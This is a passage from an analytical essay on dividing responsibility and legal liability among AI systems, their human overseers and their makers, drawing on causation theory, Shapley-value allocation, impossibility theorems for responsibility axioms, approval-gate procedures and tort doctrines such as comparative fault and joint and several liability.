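Dividing a loss by causal contribution assumes that contributions can differ in size. Wright (1988), in *Allocating Liability Among Multiple Responsible Causes*, denies that causation has degrees. Under the NESS test, a condition either was or was not a necessary element of a sufficient set. The Restatement's but-for test is also all or nothing, and the existence of other causes does not affect whether particular conduct meets it. On this view, a jury that assigns the overseer 20% of the responsibility has judged how badly she behaved compared with the others, not how much she caused. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates causation from legal responsibility and from who finally pays.

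Kaiserman, the philosopher behind Individualism, argues that contributions do come in degrees, and that wrongdoers should be liable only to the extent that their wrongs contributed to the loss. The mill example shows the appeal of his view. If one mill had discharged half the sewage and the other 25 had shared the rest, most people would say that the large mill contributed more to the stench, even if all the owners were equally careless. The Restatement (Second), as Schachtman Law quotes it, divides the damages for a single harm when a court can reasonably work out how much each cause contributed.

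The sewage example works because all the mills discharged the same kind of waste, which we can measure in gallons. An AI error and an overseer's lapse have no common unit. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines several things people can mean when they call one cause more important than another, and in the hospital case these meanings can point to different causes. If the more important cause is the one whose removal would more reliably have prevented the harm, it is the AI error. If it is the more unusual event, it could be the lapse, provided that the tool often errs and the radiologist is nearly always attentive.

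Wright seems to be right that the but-for and NESS tests provide no scale. But a court can use the figures of 100 and 30 without believing in degrees of causation, because they measure how much of the loss each party's correct conduct would have avoided on average. That is a sensible basis for dividing money. It is harder to justify choosing this measure over others that give different results.

### How much of the decision was hers?

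Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, designed a measure specifically for people who work with automation. Their aim in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) was to estimate, before anything goes wrong, how much a person will influence what a system does. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If $Z$ is the action finally taken and $Y$ is everything the machine sensed, concluded and chose, the human's share is

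$$\text{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows nothing about the particular case. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the machine did, and the model attributes this remainder to the human. Suppose a tool marks half of all scans "bleed" and half "clear", and a radiologist reverses one in ten of each. For someone who hasn't seen the tool's output, her decision is as hard to predict as a coin toss (1 bit of uncertainty). For someone who has, 0.47 bits remain, so her share is 47%.

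Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, while an operator with independent information always makes the final choice. They assume that the operator is rational and knows how good the machine is. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20%. When it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero, because such an operator nearly always follows the machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since a person with formal authority over every decision may still change very few of them.

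This is a useful warning to designers, but ResQu would be a poor way to divide a loss. The radiologist's 47% is the same whether her reversals correct the tool's errors or introduce new ones. If she ignored the tool and tossed a coin, her share would be 100%. If she approved everything without looking, it would be zero, even if a careful look would have caught a third of the errors. ResQu measures the influence a person actually has, and negligent overseers are often at fault because they had none. It also averages over many decisions, so it can't show what the overseer could have done about a particular scan.

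### A test of the flagging rule

The flagging rule from Qi, Schölkopf and Jin is also meant for people working with AI, but it assigns responsibility for individual errors. They call an error avoidable if a human deciding alone would have been right, and inevitable otherwise. The rule holds the human responsible only for inevitable errors that the AI flagged, and holds the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible for the rest.

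The test of the rule used a set of chest X-rays, some of which showed pneumonia. A simple neural network served as the AI and a stronger one, ResNet-18, served as the doctor, so no human took part. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors without a flag and 2 inevitable errors with one. The rule therefore held the AI and the designer responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, and the doctor for 2. A flag would not have prevented the 83 unflagged inevitable errors, more than half of the total, because the doctor would have made the same mistake.

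The paper also measures the blame for using the AI at all. Accuracy, scored by combining missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.896 with the doctor alone to 0.831 with the combined system. This part of the framework concerns the deployer's choice to let the tool handle most cases alone, a decision neither the tool nor the doctor made.

The division of responsibility changes sharply with how many X-rays the tool flags. If the designer set it to flag every X-ray, the doctor would decide them all. The 73 avoidable errors would disappear, but the doctor would be responsible for at least 85 errors instead of 2, despite reading the images as well as before.

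The rule also has a gap when the AI flags a case. Suppose the AI flags a scan but also shows its own tentative answer, which misleads a reviewer who would have been right without it. Under the formal definition, the error is avoidable, so the AI and the designer are responsible. But Qi, Schölkopf and Jin justify blaming them for avoidable errors by arguing that a better flag could have prevented the harm, and here the AI did raise a flag. In their conclusion, they describe the categories differently and suggest that a human may be responsible for an avoidable error after the AI has asked for help.

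A careless reviewer causes a similar problem, because the result depends on whom she is compared with when she misreads a flagged scan. If the comparison is with the same careless person working alone, the error is inevitable and she is responsible. If it is with a careful reader, the error was avoidable, and responsibility passes to the AI and its designer, even though they did what the rule required. In the running example, the tool gave a low score and raised no alarm. If this counts as an unflagged case, the AI side bears all the responsibility, whether or not an attentive reviewer would have caught the error, because the framework doesn't account for a person who is also supposed to check the cases the AI rates as safe.

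### Two cars on an icy road

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib, May 2026) combines a counterfactual test with the Shapley value. In its example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction. When they brake, the first fails to stop 20% of the time and the second 60%. Neither brakes, and they crash.

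If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib call the remaining 0.88 the attributable value and divide only that. Braking by the first vehicle alone would have reduced the chance of a crash by 0.8, and by the second alone, by 0.4. Averaging each vehicle's contribution over the two orders in which they can be counted gives degrees of responsibility of 0.64 and 0.24. Scaling 0.8 and 0.4 to add up to 0.88 would give about 0.59 and 0.29. Under either method, the vehicle with the better grip bears more responsibility because its braking would have reduced the risk more. The victims bear the other 0.12 unless the law makes someone else pay, such as whoever sent the vehicles out in the snow.

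For the running example, this method again gives 85 and 15. Mu and Najib also define a yes-or-no test, adapted from NESS, for whether a party is responsible at all. A party is responsible if its conduct and that of some group of others together guaranteed the harm, but the group's conduct alone did not. An AI error and a completely inattentive overseer together guarantee the loss, so both parties pass the test. But if an inattentive overseer notices one error in 100 by luck, nothing guarantees the loss, so neither party passes the test when a loss occurs. The numerical degrees of responsibility hardly change, going from 0.85 and 0.15 to 0.845 and 0.145.

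## Which reasonable axioms cannot all hold at once?

For the missed error, the Shapley value assigns the overseer 15 and scaling assigns her 23. We cannot always settle such differences by adopting the rule that has every property a fair rule should have, because such a rule may not exist. As the example of the assassins showed, no rule combines full allocation, symmetry and Individualism. Computer scientists have proved several more impossibility results, and three of them bear closely on people who supervise AI systems.

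### More blame for a better result

Under performance monotonicity, a rule cannot blame a party more for acting in a way that gives an equal or better result while everyone else acts as before. A rule without this property can penalise an overseer for stepping in. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule can satisfy performance monotonicity, full allocation, symmetry and the null-party axiom together.

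The proof needs only one small case, which we can picture as two technicians and a failing machine. Each technician can ignore the fault, patch it or repair it. If either repairs it, they save the machine's full value of 100. If either patches it, they save only 45 and make a proper repair impossible. If both ignore it, they lose the machine.

Suppose both ignore it. Either could have prevented the whole loss of 100 alone, so symmetry and full allocation give each a share of 50. If the first technician instead patches the machine while the second still ignores it, the loss falls to 55. The second technician could do nothing to reduce it further, so the null-party axiom gives him no share, and full allocation gives all 55 to the first. Her share rises from 50 to 55 even though she reduced the loss.

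The same case shows that the conflict doesn't depend on symmetry, so treating people and machines differently would not remove it. If the second technician had patched the machine instead, he would have borne 55 for the same reasons. Performance monotonicity therefore requires each of them to bear at least 55 when both ignore the fault, for a total of at least 110, which is more than the whole loss.

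### Trusting or overriding a wrong recommendation

An overseer can face the same difficulty. Suppose an AI system recommends a treatment, and a doctor can either trust the recommendation or override it with the standard treatment. Trusting a correct recommendation is worth 100 to the patient, and trusting a wrong one is worth nothing. The standard treatment is worth 40 either way. Here the recommendation is wrong.

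If the doctor trusts the AI's incorrect recommendation, the patient loses 100. A correct recommendation would have avoided the whole loss, and an override would have avoided 40. The override reduces the loss by 40 if it is counted first and by 0 if it is counted after the correct recommendation, so the doctor's Shapley share is the average, (40 + 0) / 2 = 20.

If the doctor overrides the recommendation, the patient loses only 60. Overriding is her best choice, and a correct recommendation alone would not help, because she would override that too. Avoiding the loss would take both a correct recommendation and a doctor who trusts it, so the Shapley value splits the 60 equally and assigns her 30. Overriding therefore raises her share by 10, even though it saves the patient 40.

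The extra charge arises because we correct the AI side first. Had the recommendation been correct, her override would have been a mistake that added 60 to the loss, but the recommendation she actually received was wrong. This problem doesn't occur with the missed bleed, because looking carefully at a scan does no harm when the AI system's score is correct. If that overseer had paid attention and still missed the bleed, her share would have been zero. The problem occurs when an overseer's intervention replaces the AI system's action with a cruder fallback, such as stopping a machine or braking hard.

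Triantafyllou and colleagues tested several rules in a simulation with this kind of override. One agent moved a figure across a grid of 64 squares, some of which carried large penalties, and sometimes misjudged the penalties. A second agent could override any move for a small penalty, and decided when to do so by estimating how reliable the first agent was. An accurate estimate gave the best result, so a rule that encourages good oversight should have blamed the second agent least when its estimate was accurate. Under the Shapley value, however, the second agent could have reduced its blame by misjudging the first agent's reliability.

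### Which of the axioms to give up

Since symmetry is not the cause, one of the other three axioms has to go. The Shapley value gives up performance monotonicity. Charging each party what it alone could have avoided gives up full allocation, and splitting every loss equally gives up the null-party axiom. *Average participation*, a rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues designed as a compromise, gives up full allocation and keeps a weaker form of performance monotonicity. The rules treat the doctor as follows:

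| Rule | Her share if she trusts | Her share if she overrides | Total charged when 100 is lost | Total charged when 60 is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 20 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| What each alone could have avoided | 40 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Equal split | 50 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Average participation | 30 | 10 | 80 | 20 |

Average participation starts from the loss that each group could have avoided. It divides this figure equally among the members of the group who are *pivotal*, meaning that their conduct could have made a difference to at least one group. Each party then receives the sum of its portions, divided by the number of possible groups. For a pivotal party $i$ among $n$ parties, the share is

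$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^n-1}\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{v(S)}{m(S)}$$

where $v(S)$ is the avoidable-loss function and $m(S)$ is the number of pivotal parties in group $S$. Parties that are not pivotal receive nothing. With two parties there are three groups: each party alone, and both together. When the doctor trusts the recommendation, she takes the 40 that she alone could have avoided and half of the 100 that the pair could have avoided, and dividing by three gives 30. When she overrides it, she takes nothing for herself alone and half of 60 for the pair, which gives 10.

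This rule assigns a total equal to the average, across all groups, of the loss each could have avoided, so the total is usually less than the full loss. The shortfall is largest when only joint action would have helped. In a second simulation, with four agents, the total fell as more agents had to change their behaviour to achieve an improvement, while the Shapley value always assigned the whole loss.

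The weaker form of performance monotonicity applies only if the better action leaves the same parties pivotal. A patch breaks this condition because the other technician can then make no difference. Under average participation, a patch that saves 45 still sensibly lowers the first technician's share from 50 to about 37, but a patch that saves only 10 raises it to 60. Average participation works well for the doctor's override because both parties remain pivotal.

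Which axiom to give up depends on what the rule is for. An equal split never penalises a good override, but it charges half the loss to an overseer whose override button was disconnected, which few people would accept. Full allocation is the easiest axiom to drop if the shares express blame, but not if they determine compensation. A court that wants full compensation and no charge for null parties has to accept some penalties for sensible overrides, unless the law separates what the parties pay from what the victim receives. For example, the law could charge the parties more in total than the loss.

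### Too little blame or too much

These calculations assume that whoever applies the rule knows how the parties behave, but an investigator usually has only logs and estimates. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose another axiom, *Blackstone consistency*, which requires that no party receive more blame under uncertainty than the same rule would assign if the facts were fully known. The name refers to the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer.

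A simple way to satisfy the axiom is to calculate each party's share under every plausible account of the facts and assign that party the lowest one. Triantafyllou and colleagues apply this to uncertainty about how the agents act, but it also works for uncertainty about what the overseer could have caught. Suppose investigators of the missed error know only that full attention would have caught between 10% and 50% of such errors. The overseer's Shapley share is then between 5 and 25, and the AI side's is between 75 and 95. Under Blackstone consistency, the overseer bears 5 and the AI side bears 75, which leaves the patient to bear the remaining 20.

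The more common practice is to choose a best estimate and treat it as fact. In the simulations, this typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Capping total blame at the actual loss did not solve the problem, because one agent could still get too much blame while another got too little. The Blackstone method never gave any agent too much blame, but it assigned less blame as the evidence got worse.

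Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that under-blaming gives agents less reason to behave well, because they expect reduced penalties. A maker that controls the logs would also gain from keeping poor ones, since every doubt lowers its share of the blame. A court could reduce this problem by resolving doubts against whichever party could have kept better records, but this would violate Blackstone consistency for that party.

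### An alarm that may be false

Sometimes the overseer lacks the facts. Suppose an AI system monitors a hospital pump that delivers a drug, and sounds an alarm when it detects an overdose. A nurse has to decide whether to stop the pump, but sees the same flashing light whether the alarm is genuine or false. Leaving the pump running will harm the patient if the alarm is genuine, and stopping it will do just as much harm if the alarm is false, because the patient needs the drug.

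*An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (Hiller, Israel and Heitzig, 2021) proves that three plausible axioms conflict in situations like this. *Knowledge symmetry* requires a rule to judge the same action alike in situations the person cannot tell apart. *Full responsibility* says that a person is fully responsible if their choice makes harm certain and every other choice would certainly have avoided it. The third axiom bans unavoidable responsibility by requiring that everyone have, from the start, a course of action guaranteed to leave them with no responsibility.

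If the nurse stops the pump on a false alarm, her choice harms the patient and the alternative would not have, so she is fully responsible. She cannot tell a false alarm from a genuine one, so knowledge symmetry makes her fully responsible for stopping the pump even when doing so saves the patient. The same reasoning applies to leaving it running. She is therefore fully responsible whatever she does and whatever happens to the patient, which the third axiom forbids.

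Hiller and colleagues' proof uses two self-driving cars that meet head-on. They avoid a crash only if both move to their right or both to their left, and neither can see which way the other will go. A ban on unavoidable responsibility can clear both cars of responsibility for a crash they could have avoided, which leaves a responsibility gap.

The paper also presents the conflict with an explicit ban on gaps in place of full responsibility. The proof of this version is less secure because it uses a case in which nature settles the unknown fact, and the paper defines the ban to cover only cases without that kind of uncertainty. The version with full responsibility does not have this weakness.

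Unavoidable responsibility is the clearest form of moral crumple zone that a formal rule can produce. Unlike the operators Elish described, the nurse fully controls the pump, but she doesn't know whether the alarm is genuine. Everyone knows afterward, so an investigator can write that she ignored a warning if the alarm was genuine, or that she interrupted treatment without checking if it was false.

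Better information removes the conflict. Suppose the maker adds a display that shows how much of the drug has reached the patient. The nurse can then tell a false alarm from a genuine one, so knowledge symmetry no longer applies. She is fully responsible if she stops the pump on a false alarm or leaves it running on a genuine one, but she can avoid both mistakes by reading the display, so all three axioms hold. If the display lets her tell which kind of alarm it is in only eight cases out of ten, the conflict remains for the rest.

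### Judging the nurse by risk or by negligence

Hiller and colleagues offer a rule for each side of the conflict. Their risk-based rule measures, for each situation the person might be in, how far the chance of harm after her action exceeds the lowest chance she could have achieved. Her score is the largest of these differences. Their negligence-based rule subtracts from this score the lowest risk score among the actions available to her, so that she is responsible only for risk she could have avoided.

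Both of the nurse's actions have a risk score of 1, because each could be the one that harms the patient. Both have a negligence score of 0, because neither is riskier than the other. The risk-based rule therefore makes her responsibility unavoidable, while the negligence-based rule leaves a gap if nobody else is responsible.

The rules differ less sharply when one action is better. In an example from the paper, a self-driving car approaches a deer. The car can swerve, which avoids a crash with a fixed probability, say 30%, or continue, which causes a crash only if the deer stays where it is. Swerving is worst if the deer would have moved anyway, because the car then takes a 70% chance of a crash that continuing would have avoided. Continuing is worst if the deer stays, because swerving would have given the car a 30% chance of avoiding the crash. The risk scores are therefore 0.7 for swerving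 and 0.3 for continuing. The negligence-based rule subtracts 0.3 from each, which gives 0.4 for swerving and 0 for continuing.

For repeated decisions, Hiller and colleagues combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ with the formula

$$1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\cdots(1-r_k)$$

An operator who twice ignores a warning of a 90% chance of disaster has a score of 0.9 after the first time and 0.99 after the second. Combining scores this way seems right for someone who keeps taking reckless chances, but it makes the risk-based rule very harsh on an overseer who must repeatedly choose among bad options. If her best action always has a risk score of 0.3, ten well-judged decisions give her a combined score of about 0.97 under the risk-based rule and 0 under the negligence-based rule.

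But the negligence-based rule can be too lenient. Both rules are based on the worst situation the nurse might be in, regardless of how likely it is. Suppose 99 alarms in 100 are genuine. A nurse who leaves the pump running raises the chance of harm from 1% to 99%, which most people would call negligent, but her negligence score is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, which uses the probabilities, would give her a blameworthiness of 0.98 before any discount for cost. When the maker or hospital has good figures on false alarms, a rule for overseers should use them.

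Full responsibility is the most reasonable assumption to weaken. Hiller and colleagues suggest requiring it only if the harm would be certain in every situation the person might be in, given what she knows. The negligence-based rule satisfies this version together with knowledge symmetry and the ban on unavoidable responsibility. Any remaining responsibility gap concerns the nurse. The AI side can be held responsible for the harm if the maker could have prevented the false alarm or provided the display. Otherwise, the harm is much like an ordinary accident.

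Giving up knowledge symmetry would solve the problem less completely. The nurse would then be responsible if she guessed wrong and not if she guessed right. Compensation often works like this, because there is nothing to pay when nobody is hurt. But she would escape responsibility only by luck, because none of her choices would guarantee it. Hiller and colleagues also object that responsibility should not depend on facts a person doesn't know. This objection is stronger against blaming her than against asking her employer's insurer to pay.

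### Who is responsible at an approval gate?

Even an overseer who knows everything relevant may have to share responsibility because of how the decision is organised. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, consider procedures in which the parties move in turn and see all earlier moves. A party is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A party is a *dictator* if, from the start, it can bring about whichever possible outcome it chooses, whatever the others do. Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure with two parties can ensure that they are never both responsible for the same outcome only if one of them is a dictator.

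Consider an approval gate, where an AI system may propose an action and a human overseer must approve it before it goes ahead. There are three ways this can end:

| AI system | Overseer | Result | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes the action | Approves it | Action goes ahead | Both |
| Proposes the action | Rejects it | No action | Overseer |
| Makes no proposal | Has nothing to decide | No action | Nobody |

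When the action goes ahead, the AI system could have prevented it by not proposing it, and the overseer could have prevented it by refusing. When the overseer rejects the proposal, only she could have guaranteed the action. When the AI system proposes nothing, neither could have guaranteed the action, because the overseer might have refused a proposal and could not have started the action herself.

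Under the gate, therefore, the AI system and the doctor are both responsible if the system proposes a harmful drug and the doctor approves it, but nobody is responsible if the system never proposes a drug that would have saved the patient. The table would be the same for a system that acts unless the overseer vetoes the action, because the model does not distinguish between approving and choosing not to veto. The difference in kind that Baum and Laux see between a gate and a switch therefore has no effect here.

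This procedure is much older than AI. Naumov and Tao note that in some of the American colonies, a bill became law only if the assembly passed it and the English king did not veto it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give a more troubling example. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board supports it and the governor then grants it. If the board refuses and the prisoner later proves to have been innocent, then under the definition nobody is responsible for the execution, because the board could not have guaranteed clemency and the governor could not overrule the board.

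Adding a second human reviewer to the approval gate creates the same gap. All three parties are now responsible for an action that goes ahead. If the first reviewer wrongly rejects a proposal, she is no longer responsible, because the second reviewer might have rejected it anyway. An extra check can reduce harmful actions and still make it harder to say who should be held responsible for a wrong refusal.

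### Why two parties need a dictator

The gate illustrates the theorem's main idea. The AI system can end the procedure early with no action, but only the overseer can choose action. Whenever she does, both could have prevented it. To avoid this, no party that can rule out an outcome may be able to leave a real choice about it to someone else instead. Naumov and Tao show that every path through the procedure must therefore reach a point where one party can choose freely among all the outcomes. They call such a procedure an *elected dictatorship*, because the earlier moves in effect select who will decide.

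With two parties, we can treat this as a race to be the first who can choose freely. The race is a finite game in which the players take turns and see every move, so one of them always has a winning strategy. That player can get to choose freely whatever the other does, and so has been a dictator from the start.

An approval gate can become a dictatorship in two ways. If the AI system can act without approval, the AI side alone is responsible. If the system only advises and the overseer is free to act or not, she alone is responsible for every outcome, even when the advice was misleading. The second arrangement avoids both responsibility gaps and shared responsibility, but it leaves the AI side with no responsibility for the quality of its advice. A maker that wanted to use the overseer as a moral crumple zone would therefore have little reason to object to it.

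Responsibility can be shared even when one agent is a dictator. Suppose an AI system decides whether to handle each case itself or pass it to a human. The system is a dictator because it can keep any case and choose either outcome. But if it passes a case to the human, who then chooses the harmful action, both are responsible, since the system could have kept the case and chosen differently.

### Sending cases through an independent router

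A third party can remove the need for a dictator. Suppose an independent router examines each case and sends it to the AI system or the overseer, and whoever receives it decides alone. The party that decides is responsible for the outcome because it could have chosen a different one. The other party had no say, and the router could not have guaranteed a different outcome, because the other party might have made the same choice. So exactly one party is responsible each time, and nobody controls the outcome from the start.

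This solution depends on the router being independent. If the maker of the AI system also designs and answers for the router, responsibility for the cases the router sends to the overseer is shared again. The definition is surprisingly favourable even to an independent router. It would never hold the router responsible, even for sending every difficult scan to a tool known to misread difficult scans. By contrast, the flagging rule from Qi, Schölkopf and Jin often holds the flag's designer responsible. The router solution avoids shared responsibility partly because its model ignores how much the choice of decision-maker affects the risk.

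In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that, when everyone can see the earlier moves and the decision is yes or no, a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. The approval gate has a gap because nobody can choose freely when the AI system makes no proposal. The router has no gaps. Neither does the AI system that can pass cases to a human, although it allows sharing. For yes-or-no decisions, then, a turn-based procedure that rules out sharing also rules out gaps, but the reverse is not true.

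A third option changes the result about gaps. Suppose an AI system rules out one of three treatments and a doctor chooses between the remaining two. The doctor can't choose freely among all three, so there is no elected dictatorship. There is no gap either, because she could always have chosen the other remaining treatment. The AI system is also responsible, since it could have ruled out the treatment she chose. Responsibility for every outcome is therefore shared, as we would expect from the theorem about sharing.

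Naumov and Tao consider a case of hidden information in which two people draw straws. Bob could always have picked the other straw, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for picking the long one when he could not tell which it was. They therefore count a party as responsible only if it could have prevented the outcome and knew how to. Under this requirement, the nurse with the ambiguous alarm is not responsible either, because she did not know how to prevent the outcome. When information is hidden, knowing that a procedure is an elected dictatorship is no longer enough to tell whether it has gaps.

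### Should anyone avoid shared responsibility?

Jiang and Naumov want to avoid shared responsibility because each party may blame the other, and each may do nothing in the belief that the other will act. These are real dangers in oversight, where an AI developer may rely on the reviewer to catch errors while the reviewer relies on the system to make few. But an approval gate is meant to share responsibility. It is safer than letting either party act alone because each can stop a harmful action. If harm occurs anyway, a rule such as the Shapley value can divide the loss. Designers of oversight have more reason to drop the demand for a single responsible party than any other assumption behind this theorem.

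Dropping the assumption that parties move in turn is less helpful. Naumov and Tao mention that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids shared responsibility without a dictator. In a committee of three, however, it does so because no member can guarantee either result, so no member is ever responsible.

One could also change the definition of responsibility, because the current one can give odd results even in simple cases. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. In their model, the lorry driver could not have stopped in time, but the uncle could have prevented the crash by driving on. The definition therefore makes the uncle solely responsible, even though he was trying to obey the law. It ignores whether the lorry driver had a duty to leave more space.

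The gap at the approval gate arises from requiring a guarantee. Under that requirement, the AI system is not responsible for failing to propose a life-saving drug, because the overseer might have rejected it, even if she has approved every such proposal for years. Under a but-for test, the AI side is responsible if she would in fact have approved the drug. In that case, the Shapley value also assigns the AI side the whole loss, because the overseer could have done nothing without a proposal and would have approved one.

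## How does the law share a loss between an overseer and a maker?

Courts have to reach a verdict even when the axioms conflict. They use a few doctrines, most of them much older than AI, to decide who is liable, how large each share is, and who pays if one party can't. How much an overseer owes can depend on which doctrine applies.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that someone owed a duty of care, acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused harm. The radiologist in the running example was careless, but with a catch rate of only 30% she pays nothing under the ordinary but-for test. Some courts make an exception in medical cases and compensate patients for a lost chance. If the maker carelessly released a tool that it knew missed small bleeds, the maker pays 100. If the maker and the hospital both took reasonable care, the patient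 bears the loss of 100. With the same standard of care, the radiologist would have paid 30 under the Shapley value.

The law judges people by what a reasonable person would do, so it can hold them to a standard they are personally unable to meet. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer's badly built haystack caught fire and the flames destroyed his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his best judgment, but the court held that this was no defence. Similarly, a court can take account of the forty scans waiting for the radiologist, because any competent reader would have faced them, but not of her reading more slowly than her colleagues. Her responsibility is not strictly unavoidable, because she could have refused the work, though an employee may not feel free to do that.

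### Percentages of fault

If better evidence puts the catch rate at 60%, the radiologist's lapse counts as a cause. If the maker was careless too, a court that applies comparative fault must assign each of them a percentage of the responsibility. Under the Restatement (Third), the court considers two factors, with no formula for combining them: the nature of each party's risky conduct, including the party's awareness of the risk or indifference to it, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

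According to UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability*, a Canadian casebook, Canadian courts compare only how far each party departed from the standard of care, not causal strength. One factor they consider, however, is how much opportunity the party had to prevent the damage. Under British Columbia's Negligence Act, a court that can't establish different degrees of fault must divide liability equally, which resembles the symmetry axiom. Nobody is liable under the Act for damage to which their fault did not contribute, which resembles the null-party axiom.

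In practice the percentages vary widely. Votruba (2020), in *Dividing Responsibility*, asked 210 Americans about Rick, who speeds through fog and hits a bus that has run out of petrol and partly blocks the road. Among those who thought Rick negligent, his average share was 63%, but 26% of them gave him less than half, 16% exactly half and 58% more than half. Appeal courts seldom correct such differences. Votruba quotes the Minnesota Supreme Court, which overturns a jury's division only if no evidence reasonably supports it or it is clearly against the weight of the evidence. Two overseers with identical records can therefore receive different shares.

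### When the overseer is the victim

Some overseers are hurt by the systems they supervise. Suppose a warehouse worker monitoring a robot looks away, and the robot runs into her. Her loss is 100. She sues the maker, and the jury finds her and the maker each 50% at fault.

Under contributory negligence, a claimant who was even slightly careless recovers nothing. The doctrine goes back to the English case *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), and Votruba found in 2019 that Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still followed it. Courts elsewhere once softened it by letting a careless claimant recover in full if the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the injury. That exception rarely helps overseers, because they usually have the last chance themselves.

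Under pure comparative fault, the worker would recover 50, and she would still recover something if she were 90% at fault. Votruba counted twelve states with this rule, though Florida and Louisiana have since moved away from it. Most states bar claims when the claimant's fault passes a cutoff. Under the 50 percent rule, which 23 states used, a claimant is barred only if she is more than half at fault, so the worker still recovers 50. Under the 49 percent rule, which ten states used, a claimant must be less than half at fault, so the worker recovers nothing.

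The two cutoffs differ by only one percentage point, but the difference often matters because people assigning fault favour multiples of ten, and an even split is a natural verdict when both sides were careless. The 49 percent rule also breaks symmetry, since the worker bears 100 and the maker bears nothing even though they are equally at fault.

### When one party cannot pay

If several wrongdoers caused one injury, *joint and several liability* lets the victim collect the full award from any of them. Whoever pays more than its share can claim a contribution from the others. Under *several liability*, each wrongdoer owes only its own share. The choice between these rules determines who bears the loss when a wrongdoer is insolvent, immune or impossible to find.

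Vandall's *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* traces joint and several liability to an English case of 1613 and discusses the modern case that critics most often use against it. A woman was hurt at Walt Disney World when her fiancé's car bumped hers on a racing ride. The jury assigned 14% of the fault to her, 85% to him and 1% to Disney. The couple had since married, and Florida law did not then let her collect from her husband, so Disney paid both its own share and his, which came to 86% of the damages, or about $75,000.

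The American Law Institute adopted its Restatement on apportionment in 1999, after comparative fault had spread to nearly every state. The Restatement set out five alternatives, called tracks, and left the choice to each state. Suppose a jury finds the maker 50% at fault, a freelance radiologist 30%, and the patient 20% for ignoring advice to return if his headache got worse. The loss is 100, of which 60 is economic (care and lost wages) and 40 is pain and suffering. The radiologist has no insurance and no money.

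| Track | Who covers the radiologist's 30 | Maker pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: joint and several | Maker | 80 | 20 |
| B: several | Patient | 50 | 50 |
| C: joint and several, with reallocation | Both, in proportion to their fault | 71 | 29 |
| D: joint and several above a threshold, here 50% | Maker | 80 | 20 |
| E: joint and several for economic losses only | Maker 18, patient 12 | 68 | 32 |

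Under Track D, a small change in the maker's share of responsibility can greatly change what it owes. If the jury had given the maker 49% and the patient 21%, the maker would pay 49 instead of 79.

Vandall regards the tracks as tort reform in disguise, written for insurers and defence lawyers, and argues that one odd case was a poor reason to weaken a rule that had worked for centuries. Vandall adds that Disney had designed the ride and could judge its risk far better than its guests could. An AI maker can often judge the risk of its system far better than the people the system affects. But a rule that makes someone with 1% of the fault pay 86% of the loss is hard to reconcile with any of the formulas for dividing responsibility, and makes sense only as insurance for the victim.

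Several liability gives the maker more reason to blame the overseer, because every percentage point of fault assigned to her reduces what the maker owes, whether or not she can pay. In Texas, defendants can designate other people as responsible without bringing them into the case, according to ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability*, a survey by a group that campaigns to limit lawsuits. A maker could thus shift a share of the blame to a radiologist whom the patient chose not to sue and who has little reason to defend herself. Under joint and several liability, the maker would have to pay the patient first and then pursue the radiologist for her share.

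### Defective products and responsible employers

American product liability law recognises defects in manufacture, design, and instructions or warnings. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A single wrong output doesn't prove a defect, since even the best available tool may miss some bleeds. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product.

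The patient may have a stronger claim against the maker over the screen's design than over the system's error. Suppose the maker could, at little cost, have highlighted doubtful regions of the scan and so raised an attentive reader's catch rate from 30% to 80%. Leaving this out could make the design defective. But the patient must also show that the change would have helped the radiologist who read the scan, and she barely looked at it. That would be easier to show for a display that catches a distracted reader's eye than for one that requires careful study.

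Makers often use their warnings as a defense, as the autopilot maker Bendix did successfully in 1962. For example, a manual might state that a radiologist must independently review every scan. Under the Restatement on products, a warning does not excuse a maker that could reasonably have removed the danger through design. Without that rule, a maker could shift much of its liability to overseers by adding a sentence to the manual.

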